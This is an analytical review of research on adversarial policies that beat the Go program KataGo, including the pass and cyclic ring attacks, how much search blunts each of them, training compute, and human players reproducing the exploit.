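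The 20% and 40% win rates both come from training directly against the full 800 simulations. Timbers and colleagues then tried a curriculum that started with one simulation and rose through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to 800, keeping the learner's network from each stage to the next. They describe the results as around 90%. Wang and colleagues, going by the published curves, put the win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. If the learner played both colours equally, 65% means an exploitability of at least 0.3, whereas 20% or 40% would not have shown any. The direct attacks won less than half their games because of how the learner trained, but someone who saw only those results could have attributed the failure to the victim's search.

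The AlphaZero result is weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo result. The AlphaZero copy was proprietary and had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength through chains of other programs. Their estimates for 800 simulations range from the level of the world's top 300 or so players to slightly better than the best human. Timbers and colleagues also do not report how their trained learner did against other opponents, so it may have found a specific blind spot, or it may have become a good Go player that was particularly well prepared for this victim. The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins against KataGo must come from a specific blind spot.

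### Why the victim's search is expensive for the attacker

The finished cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one day of work by a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That percentage is probably too high, because they intended their total for KataGo, 15,881 GPU-days, as a minimum. KataGo's developers recorded 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier phase of training, but volunteers supplied the computing power for the rest. For that later phase, the researchers assumed that each piece of training data took as much computation as before. It probably took more, because the later phase used larger networks and more search, although KataGo also stores and reuses evaluations, which may have offset some of the increase. If the true total was 22,000 GPU-days, the adversary took 10% as much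 computation to train as KataGo.

Most of the adversary's computation went into playing games. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but used an average of 190 seconds of V100 time per game, compared with 24 for KataGo. The earlier adversary that won by passing, whose victims never searched, needed only 19 seconds per game and 20 GPU-days in total.

Most of the computation in a practice game goes to the victim's search. In a game of 300 moves, each player moves 150 times, so a victim with 131,072 visits per move uses nearly 20 million visits, while an adversary with 600 visits per move uses 90,000. Each doubling of the victim's search roughly doubles the computation per practice game, and the attacker must play hundreds of thousands of these games. In the AlphaZero experiments, Timbers and colleagues similarly used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play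 the games and four older TPUv2 chips to train the network.

The adversary needed much less than its full training to beat a victim with a moderate amount of search. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo, it won 65% of its games against the 4,096-visit victim. After 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days, which included training against victims with far more search, raised that figure by less than two percentage points. KataGo's training-compute robustness at 4,096 visits, in Tseng and colleagues' terms, is therefore at most 750 GPU-days for a 50% win rate.

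The adversary needs very little search in an actual game. Against a victim fixed at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 brought no improvement and may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategy does not depend on looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that A-MCTS-S models the victim as a KataGo that doesn't search, so more visits help it find the best play against that model rather than against the opponent it is facing.

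The adversary also did not have to train against KataGo at full strength. KataGo used at most 131,072 visits during training, yet the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million, about 76 times as many. A defender who adds search must run the extra visits on every move of every game, while the attacker trains the adversary once and can do so against far fewer visits than the victim will use in play. This advantage depends on the exploit continuing to work as search increases, which it may not. When the same adversary had trained for 220 million steps, it could reliably beat KataGo without search, but 4,096 visits were enough to stop it almost completely.

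## Go exploits that a little search removes

Search works best against an exploit when the punishment immediately follows the victim's mistake. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, for example, won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while KataGo was behind on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo didn't search, and not at all once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Some cruder attacks stopped working at four visits.

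### Why KataGo passes too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not have saved them, and remove them before counting. Programs usually play by Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step. Each player scores a point for every one of her stones on the board and for every empty point in an area that borders only her stones. A single enemy stone left inside a large area can therefore stop all the empty points around it from counting.

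Wang and colleagues used a slightly more forgiving version, which automatically removes enemy stones from "pass-alive" areas. Roughly, an area is pass-alive if its owner would keep it even if she passed for the rest of the game.

The pass adversary takes a small corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and scatters weak stones around KataGo's area. FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a web page of sample games from the same project, notes that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones. KataGo passes instead, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the territory it has not finished securing. Using 600 visits, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's strongest network playing without search.

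The value network was badly wrong in these games. In a sample of 250, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. In fact, it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network could predict the final score to within about two points, so these positions are not inherently hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues think that KataGo misjudged the positions because they look very different from the games it trained on.

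Lan and colleagues object that people don't count dead stones as alive when they score a game, and that KataGo would win these games under a realistic judgment. That is a fair point about human Go, but KataGo had been trained to play under the rules by which it lost. Its network receives the rules as an input, and no other set of rules was more common in its training.

KataGo also has an option, friendlyPassOk, which lets it pass as a human would, without first capturing dead stones. One of the researchers, who was close to a beginner at Go, imitated the adversary's style by hand and beat a KataGo program with this option on. The same imitation failed against KataGo as configured for the experiments, so the trained adversary was doing more than exploiting the human convention for passing.

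### How a few visits reveal the loss

KataGo only has to search two moves ahead, its own pass and then the adversary's, to find that passing loses. The two passes end the game, so the result no longer depends on the value network's estimate.

A rough calculation suggests that about 20 visits could be enough for KataGo to avoid the mistake. Suppose its policy network gives the adversary's pass a probability of 10%. The value network gives all of the adversary's replies about the same low value, so the search divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to their probabilities. About one in the first ten visits that follow KataGo's pass will then try the adversary's pass. That visit returns a loss, and the average for passing drops from 0.995 to about 0.90. A move that captures a stray stone, rated at 0.99, now looks better. It needs another ten visits or so to become the most visited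 move, which brings the total to about 20. The 10% is only an assumption, but the experiments found a similar number.

The adversary, using 200 visits per move, won all 160 games against KataGo without search but only 15.3% of games when KataGo used eight visits. In both cases it planned its moves as if KataGo did not search. When it instead simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 87.8% of games against eight visits but only 8% against 16. Neither method could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

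If the adversary played both colours equally, its 87.8% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at eight visits was at least 0.76, although the 15.3% result alone would not have shown any exploitability. Exact simulation presumably helps because KataGo with eight visits still passes too early in some positions, and the adversary can identify them. FAR AI report that in the games the adversary lost at this setting, KataGo played on until the board was very full.

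When KataGo searched with eight visits, giving the adversary more visits did not raise its win rate as long as it modelled KataGo as a player without search.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at about the level of the world's top 500 players with eight visits and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. The pass attack therefore stops working at far fewer visits than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

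The researchers also stopped the attack without using search, by forbidding KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the pass adversary, which confirms that passing had caused its earlier losses.

But the rule created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. If the rule stops KataGo from passing, it may have to move there. In one example, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, but with the rule it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Search cannot prevent this because the rule removes the pass after the search has finished. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions consistently, but it lost to KataGo playing without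 the rule.

### Attacks written by hand

Wang and colleagues also wrote four simple attacks, inspired by the trained adversary's behavior, to see whether a crude imitation would be enough:

- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral fills the same ring in a fixed counterclockwise order.
- Random picks any legal move with equal probability.
- Mirror copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

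All four pass when KataGo has passed and ending the game would win.

Edge did best of the simple attacks, winning 45% of its games as White against the strongest network without search. When the simple attacks won, it was usually because of the 6.5 bonus points White gets for moving second, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned considerably more than playing near the edge and waiting for a pass.

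An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, did much worse. It was still a strong Go network, but without search it lost every game to Edge and every game to Random, which chose its moves at random.

Just four visits of search made both networks much harder to exploit, and with four or more, none of the attacks worked well against the stronger one. With the rule against early passing, the stronger network rarely lost even without search, and then only to Mirror. This suggests that nearly all the attacks' wins had come from the same passing mistake.

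### Stones added to a position

In the added-stone experiments described earlier, Lan and colleagues tested the networks of four Go programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Search made the tests much slower, so they tried it only with KataGo, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

They looked for two kinds of error. A wrong evaluation is an estimate of the program's chance of winning that is off by at least 50 percentage points. A bad move lowers the chance of winning by at least that much. The attack succeeded on a game if it found an altered position anywhere in the game that produced the error. The table shows the share of games in which the attack succeeded.

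| KataGo's visits | Wrong evaluation, one added stone | Wrong evaluation, one or two | Bad move, one added stone | Bad move, one or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves at 50 visits, but in the detailed results this is the rate of wrong evaluations.)

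A very short search did not help KataGo choose better moves. With five visits, a single added stone was enough to cause a bad move in every game, compared with 84% of games without search. The large improvement came between 25 and 50 visits.

The success rates also understate how much search helped, because the attack could choose from around 600,000 altered positions in an average game and needed only one to succeed. It ran KataGo on about 3,300 positions per game at five visits and almost 90,000 at 50 visits. The mistakes also became less obvious with search. Amateurs who were shown the original best move could confirm all of the sampled bad moves by networks without search, but only 70% of those by programs that searched.

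Lan and colleagues used KataGo itself, with 800 visits, to decide which move or evaluation was correct. They also had it evaluate the position after the move that had been best before they added the stones, in case the search would otherwise miss that move. They counted an altered position as an error only if this longer search judged it correctly. Their results therefore include only mistakes that KataGo can correct with more visits and a hint, so they cannot show whether some errors survive much longer searches.

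Wang and colleagues' objection that the altered move history is unrealistic also applies to these results. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found.

One of their experiments supports the objection. They found that the networks rely heavily on which move was played last, so they averaged the policy output for the actual order of moves with the output for a rearranged order. Without any search, this reduced the share of games with a bad move from 84% to 58% for one added stone, and from 100% to 89% for one or two. At least some of the errors therefore came from the strange move history rather than the stones on the board.

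### An adversary that never trained against search

In the pass attack and in the clearest of Lan and colleagues' examples, search needs to look only a move or two ahead to reach a position that KataGo scores correctly. In the pass attack, two passes end the game and the rules determine the score. In Lan and colleagues' example, KataGo's network correctly evaluates Black as ahead after the move that kills the white group. A few dozen visits are enough for search to try the right move, provided the policy network does not rate it too low.

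However, the pass adversary had trained only against victims without search, so its training did not reward finding a version of the trick that would work against 32 visits. The hand-written attacks could not learn one. The cyclic adversary learned to beat searching victims only after much more training, some of it against search. Wang and colleagues did not train the pass adversary this way, because they blocked its trick before they began training against search.

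An adversary trained against search would have to find positions in which KataGo would pass but its policy network gives a very low probability to the opponent passing in reply. By the same rough calculation as before, if that probability were 0.1% instead of 10%, the search would need about a thousand visits after KataGo's own pass to try the opponent's pass once. Nobody has reported whether such positions exist, or whether an adversary could reach them in a game.

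## The cyclic attack on KataGo at up to ten million visits

The cyclic attack leaves more moves between KataGo's mistake and the punishment than the pass attack does. The cyclic adversary won most of its games at every search level Wang and colleagues tried, up to ten million visits per move, although its win rate fell as KataGo searched more. These results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from one KataGo network, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time.

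### How the attack works on the board

In Go, stones of one colour that are connected along the lines of the board form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either eye has no liberties, so it achieves nothing. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it is lost, even though the opponent may need many more moves to capture it.

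The adversary first places a small group in one quarter of the board, in an area that KataGo goes on to dominate. KataGo surrounds this group with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then builds a looser wall around the ring, which now has no connection to KataGo's other stones and lacks two eyes. The adversary fills the ring's liberties one at a time while KataGo plays elsewhere. When the adversary fills the last one, it captures the ring and takes over the area.

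KataGo's moves are reasonable until quite late. Surrounding a small enemy group is normally good play, and in one game that a human won with the same attack, KataGo's best move completed the ring. The mistake comes later, when KataGo does not play a move to save the ring.

*Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, follows one game. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, wrote the commentary. KataGo searched with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary was a slightly earlier version than the final one. The adversary's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build its inner group, which a human player would have considered dead. Elsewhere it kept close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre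 that it leaves many of the adversary's moves there unanswered.

At move 74, the adversary started using its "dead" stones to help surround the ring. Surrounding it took more than a hundred moves, and until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

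The results are usually lopsided because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the website, shows eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections. The trap also needs space, and the adversary formed rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 × 12.

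### KataGo's estimate of its chances

In games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

In some games KataGo's estimate swings back and forth before the capture. In one game, with 4,096 visits per move, it fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, and was back above 99% by move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and was below 1% at move 272, one move before the capture. The players were fighting a ko at the time, taking turns to recapture a single stone and having to play elsewhere in between. KataGo's search apparently found the capture in some of these positions and missed it again a few moves later.

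David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation for the underlying misjudgment in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong article about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably has to pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is three, and the current stone adds one liberty, the total going west is four. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total can go all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might look as safe as a group with ten.

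To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu thinks training did little to encourage this, because large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand games.

The article's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. Wang and colleagues also found a few channels in the 26th layer of the network whose activity changed sharply when the researchers broke a ring by changing one stone.

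Later evidence makes it less likely that convolution is the main cause. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, reports that the original attack still worked against a Go program the researchers trained with a different kind of network. The rarity of large rings in training could affect either kind of network.

Whatever the cause, averaging does little to correct the misjudgment, because almost every position the search visits contains the same ring.

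### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. Some games were against KataGo as released, and others were against the version with the rule that prevents early passing. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of plausible true win rates given the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
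|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | with passing rule | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (no search) | as released | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | with passing rule | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | as released | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | as released | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | as released | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

(An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, which is within the same interval.)

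The adversary had trained only against the version with the passing rule, but at 4,096 visits it did slightly better against KataGo as released. It is therefore unlikely that the adversary was exploiting some odd behavior caused by the rule.

Fifty games are enough to show that KataGo is exploitable at ten million visits. The lower end of the interval is 58%, so the adversary very probably wins more than half its games. If the adversary played both colours equally often, its 72% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.44. Using the lower end of the interval instead reduces that bound to about 0.15.

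The samples are too small to show whether going from one million to ten million visits helped KataGo. The adversary won five fewer games at ten million, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the extra search had no effect. The decline in the adversary's win rate from 4,096 visits is much clearer. KataGo won 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, equivalent to one or two in 50, compared with 9 in 50 at one million and 14 in 50 at ten million.

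The longest searches were also somewhat weaker than their visit counts suggest. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran many visits in parallel, using ten threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a fixed number of visits, using more threads tends to make KataGo weaker. KataGo might have done better if it had run its ten million visits one after another.

### Ten million visits in proportion

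Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 128 visits per move. 4,096 visits is 32 times that number, and ten million is about 78,000 times. They based the estimate on a chain of comparisons that starts with ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook's researchers. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, using 80,000 rollouts per move (a rollout here is the same as a visit). KataGo lost 36 of 50 games to the cyclic adversary at ten million visits per move, 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo used.

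At more than an hour per move on consumer hardware, KataGo would spend over six days calculating its half of a 300-move game.

Converting the win rates into Elo points, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, shows how slowly search helps. The adversary performs about 620 points better than KataGo with 4,096 visits, and about 160 points better than KataGo with ten million visits. KataGo therefore gains around 460 points from about 2,400 times as much search.

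In ordinary play, KataGo gains much more strength from a much smaller increase in search. The researchers estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, a 50-fold increase, is worth about 830 points against other versions of KataGo. This figure is approximate because they extrapolated it from the trend for an older network. Even allowing for that and for the effect of the threads, search seems to help much less against the cyclic adversary than against an ordinary opponent.

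If the trend between 4,096 and ten million visits continued, KataGo would need about 160 million visits per move, taking more than 16 hours, to win half its games against the adversary. The uncertainty in the ten-million-visit result alone means the number could be anywhere from about 20 million to about seven billion, and the trend might not continue. In some individual positions from the adversary's games, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

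The adversary's falling win rate also doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. More search makes KataGo's replies harder for the adversary to predict, and searches longer than any in the adversary's training may produce moves that the adversary has rarely encountered. KataGo may also form fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to someone who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if she is bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

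KataGo may win without detecting the danger. In all ten games Pelrine examined that the adversary lost, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with just one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary missed its chance to capture. In the others, KataGo broke through the outer wall by capturing some of the wall's stones or by connecting the ring to another group. Pelrine notes that these were typically moves a player with a large lead would make anyway to finish the game. KataGo had only 1,600 visits in these games, so its wins at much higher visit counts may have happened differently.

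### Do low win rates against other programs show a flaw?

The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won eight of 132 games (6.1%, 95% interval about 3–12%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and five of 142 (3.5%, 95% interval about 1–8%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 rollouts. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

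One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought the low win rates suggested that the problem was specific to KataGo. One of the paper's authors replied for the team that even the 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo clearly demonstrates a flaw. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would, by the usual rating formula, be among the best 250 players in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it should take at least the skill of a top professional. The adversary is far weaker than that. The author who wrote the reply, a novice, had beaten it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

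Ratings are a poor guide to a non-transitive player like this one, but the reply relies only on the fact that someone who loses to beginners should almost never beat ELF OpenGo. According to the paper, the adversary's wins against both programs also came from the cyclic attack, so they were not accidents. Still, win rates this low do not show that either program's exploitability is above zero.

Wu supplied more direct evidence by running the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source program, on test positions by hand. All three misjudged ring-shaped groups as badly as KataGo did. The commenter withdrew the objection after the authors' reply. People have since beaten several other programs with cyclic attacks, including Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

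An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers' summary of their own work, explains how other programs could share KataGo's weakness even though the adversary rarely manages to exploit it in them. The adversary is losing while it sets its trap, so its opponent can stay ahead with many different moves, some of which happen to spoil the trap. The adversary has learned which of these KataGo tends not to play, so it can leave them available. Another program may play one by chance, without detecting any danger. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes several mistakes that KataGo fails to punish, and a different opponent has a new chance to punish each one.

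### A human expert against 100,000 visits

The same commenter had noticed that people who use the attack play more carefully than the adversary. Once they have a winning position, they usually close off every way for the program to recover, even those it seems unlikely to find. If that is right, a human should be able to transfer the attack to other programs more easily than the adversary can.

Pelrine's results fit this. He studied the adversary's game records and then played the attack himself, without computer help during the games. *Human games*, the website's collection of these matches, reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. He also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, more than the adversary had faced from that program. Nine games are too few to measure his win rate precisely, but six wins are hard to reconcile with the adversary's 6.1% win rate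 unless he used the attack much more effectively or Leela Zero's smaller search made a very large difference.

Pelrine also beat KataGo when it searched with 100,000 visits. KataGo was using a newer network than in the main experiments, one the researchers expected to be at least as strong. Following the usual plan, Pelrine had placed his inner group by move 36 and surrounded KataGo's ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that part of the board could avoid capture. Wang and colleagues do not give his win rate against either program at 100,000 visits.

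Pelrine played his largest set of games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available to play on KGS. He won 14 of 15. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then let it start with three, five and finally nine extra stones on the board, and won each time. A top professional given nine extra stones would be expected to beat any human or machine practically every time.

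These wins also show that the attack does not require querying KataGo's network. Pelrine had no access to the network during play. He did not need to reproduce an exact sequence of moves, because he could adapt his strategy to the program's replies. Even at 100,000 visits, KataGo's search did not reliably find a defense.

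## How much search KataGo needs to find the saving move

KataGo wins more games against the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but not necessarily because it judges rings better. Longer searches also make KataGo's moves harder to predict and less familiar to the adversary, and may lead KataGo to form fewer rings.

To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues removed the adversary from the experiment. They took positions in which KataGo had already formed a ring and could still save it, reran the search with more visits, and checked which move it ranked first. Only the amount of search changes in this test, because the ring is the same every time and there is no opponent to mispredict KataGo's moves.

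### Sixteen positions that 1,600 visits got wrong

The first positions come from games that KataGo lost while using 1,600 visits per move. Its opponent was the adversary after 498 million training steps. By then, the adversary had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. Pelrine went through each game to find the last position from which KataGo would still win if both sides played perfectly. An earlier mistake might not have cost KataGo the game, because the adversary often plays moves that turn a won position into a lost one.

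Pelrine chose ten of the positions because their good and bad moves were fairly clear-cut. In many Go positions, a player can make a threat that the opponent must answer at once, which postpones the decision without changing anything. If KataGo ranks such a move first, it has neither saved the ring nor lost it. KataGo still did this in a few of the chosen positions, and the table counts those moves separately.

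The last column covers six other games, in which the ring was captured only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. Wang and colleagues tested these to see whether KataGo could still miss the saving move in such short traps when it searched longer.

| KataGo's visits | Saving move (of 10) | Delaying move (of 10) | Losing move (of 10) | Saving move, three-move traps (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
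| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first row contains zeros because the researchers used only positions that KataGo had got wrong. KataGo's search is partly random, so a second search of the same length might have found the saving move in some of them. But even with 5,000 visits, KataGo found it in only two of the sixteen positions, so luck probably explains little of the later improvement.

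The number of visits needed varied a lot between positions. Two of the ten needed no more than 5,000, while in another KataGo still chose a losing move at 250,000 and found the saving move at 500,000. In one position, KataGo found the saving move with 50,000 visits, chose a delaying move with 100,000, and returned to the saving move with 250,000. A single search at each setting therefore gives only a rough estimate of the threshold.

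Across both groups, KataGo found the saving move in 13 of 16 positions (81%, 95% interval about 54–96%) with 500,000 visits. On the hardware that needs over an hour for ten million visits, a search of this size would take a little over three minutes per move, which is slow but usable. The benefit can be very large, since KataGo lost these sixteen games by between 27.5 and 154.5 points, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

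In one of the six three-move traps, KataGo still missed the saving move at 500,000 visits, so the researchers tried longer searches. It missed the move again at one million visits but found it at both 2.5 million and ten million. KataGo therefore needed between about 600 and 1,600 times as much search as it had used in the game to avoid losing a group three moves later.

These results are good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgment of rings, rather than only making the adversary's job harder. They are weaker evidence of how many games the extra search would save. KataGo had many chances to rescue each ring before the last one, and with a longer search it might have taken one of them. It might also have saved the ring and then fallen into the next trap.

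### Five positions that a billion visits got wrong

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished adversary, which had trained against KataGo using up to 131,072 visits per move. They took five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits per move, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have saved the game. When they gave KataGo a billion visits in those positions, it still chose a losing move in all five.

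A billion visits is about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. At the speed mentioned above, one move would take more than four days.

The choice of positions does not by itself explain this result. Positions where a million visits had already failed are bound to be hard, but the researchers chose the first sixteen in the same way, from games in which KataGo's search had just failed. About 310 times as much search fixed 13 of those 16 mistakes, while 1,000 times as much fixed none of the five here. If the two sets were equally hard to fix with these increases, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 360 tries. So the finished adversary's traps were too deep for the search used against them by a much larger margin than the older version's traps were.

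Five positions are still a small sample. Even if a billion visits could solve half of all such positions, five failures in a row would happen about 3% of the time. The experiment shows that KataGo can miss the saving move even with a billion visits, but not what share of the adversary's wins come from such positions. Wang and colleagues conclude that more search alone is unlikely to fix the vulnerability without revolutionary progress in hardware. That seems right if "fix" means that KataGo always finds the saving move. But KataGo with a billion visits might not lose most of its games, because it could avoid some traps earlier and the adversary also makes mistakes.

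Where Pelrine and KataGo disagree, two facts support Pelrine's answer, although KataGo is a much stronger player and one would normally trust its choice after a billion visits. First, KataGo was also confident during the games themselves and then lost the ring. Second, in 14 of the 16 easier positions, KataGo chose Pelrine's move once it had enough visits, counting the one position that needed up to 2.5 million. Neither fact proves that his saving move works in the five hardest positions.

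An exact solver would show which move is best without relying on human judgment. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares KataGo with such a solver on a set of endgame puzzles, but the solver depends on each puzzle being a sum of separate smaller games. A fight over a large ring doesn't divide this way, because it involves several groups that depend on each other.

### The adversary learns to set longer traps

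Wang and colleagues suspected that the finished adversary's traps were harder because KataGo's fatal mistake came earlier. To check, they randomly picked 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to the capture of the ring.

They assumed the adversary would capture as quickly as possible, since in a real game KataGo may resign first, or the adversary may wait if the ring cannot escape. But they counted delaying moves that KataGo played, because the search may have treated them as serious options. They also replaced one game that had an unusually complicated ko fight.

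The average was 6.36 moves in the low-search games (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 in the high-search games (standard deviation 2.69). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

The obvious explanation is that the adversary learned to set longer traps when its training opponents searched more. Another is that KataGo with ten million visits may survive the short traps, so the games it loses will mostly contain long ones even if the adversary hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this effect but say it cannot be substantial, because the adversary still wins about three-quarters of its games.

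Short traps could account for a fairly substantial part of the gap in average trap length between the low-search and high-search games. In the paper's data, six of the 25 low-search games had a three-move trap, while none of the high-search games had a trap shorter than five moves. Six in 25 is also close to the share of games that the finished adversary loses at ten million visits. Without those six games, the low-search average rises from 6.36 to about 7.4 moves, which closes roughly half the gap.

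This is close to the most that selection could explain, because it assumes that KataGo escaped all the shortest traps and none of the others. The adversary's training history also suggests that it learned something, since it began to set longer traps late in training, at the same time as its results against searching victims improved sharply. Selection and learning most likely both contribute, but the data can't separate them because the two sets of games differ in both the adversary's training and KataGo's search.

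### Why two more moves can cost far more search

Two moves can make a difference even to a program that can search a billion positions. If the count includes both players' moves, as move numbers in Go do, it means one more move by each side. The adversary's is another quiet move that fills one of the ring's liberties. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe, so it gives such a move a low probability.

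Suppose the policy network gives each quiet move a probability of 5%, and the value network thinks all of the adversary's moves are about equally hopeless, so that the visits follow the probabilities. The share of visits in which the adversary plays every quiet move it needs is

- one quiet move: 0.05 = 1 in 20
- two quiet moves: 0.05² = 1 in 400
- three quiet moves: 0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

Each additional pair of moves makes the capture 20 times harder to find. At a probability of 1%, it would be 100 times harder. These figures cover only finding the capture once. KataGo must then search more to outweigh the wrong evaluations it has already collected.

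The number of visits needed rises even faster if the network rates the quiet moves clearly below the adversary's other options. Under the PUCT rule, a move that the network rates worse by g and gives probability P gets its nth visit only after about (n · g / cP)² visits to the position before it. With g = 0.2, P = 0.05 and c = 1, the search tries one quiet move after 16 visits. It tries a second only when the position after the first has had 16 visits of its own, which takes about 4,100 visits in total. A third takes about 270 million.

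The same squaring produces the enormous numbers in the worst case that Orseau and Munos analysed. KataGo's situation is probably closer to the first calculation. When it estimates its own chance of winning at 99%, it gives the adversary at most a 1% chance, which leaves little room to rate one of the adversary's moves much lower than another.

The chess experiments with UCT provide some support, although UCT has no policy network. UCT usually missed traps that were two moves deeper than ones it recognised. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the effort it wasted on irrelevant positions appeared to grow exponentially with the depth of the trap. In a seven-move trap, nearly 95% of its visits went deeper than the seven moves that mattered.

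Length alone can't explain the difficulty in Go, though. The three-move traps leave hardly any room for quiet moves, yet KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits and needed more than a million for one. If anything, they were harder than the ten positions Pelrine chose without regard to length. With 50,000 visits, KataGo solved a third of the three-move traps and half of the others.

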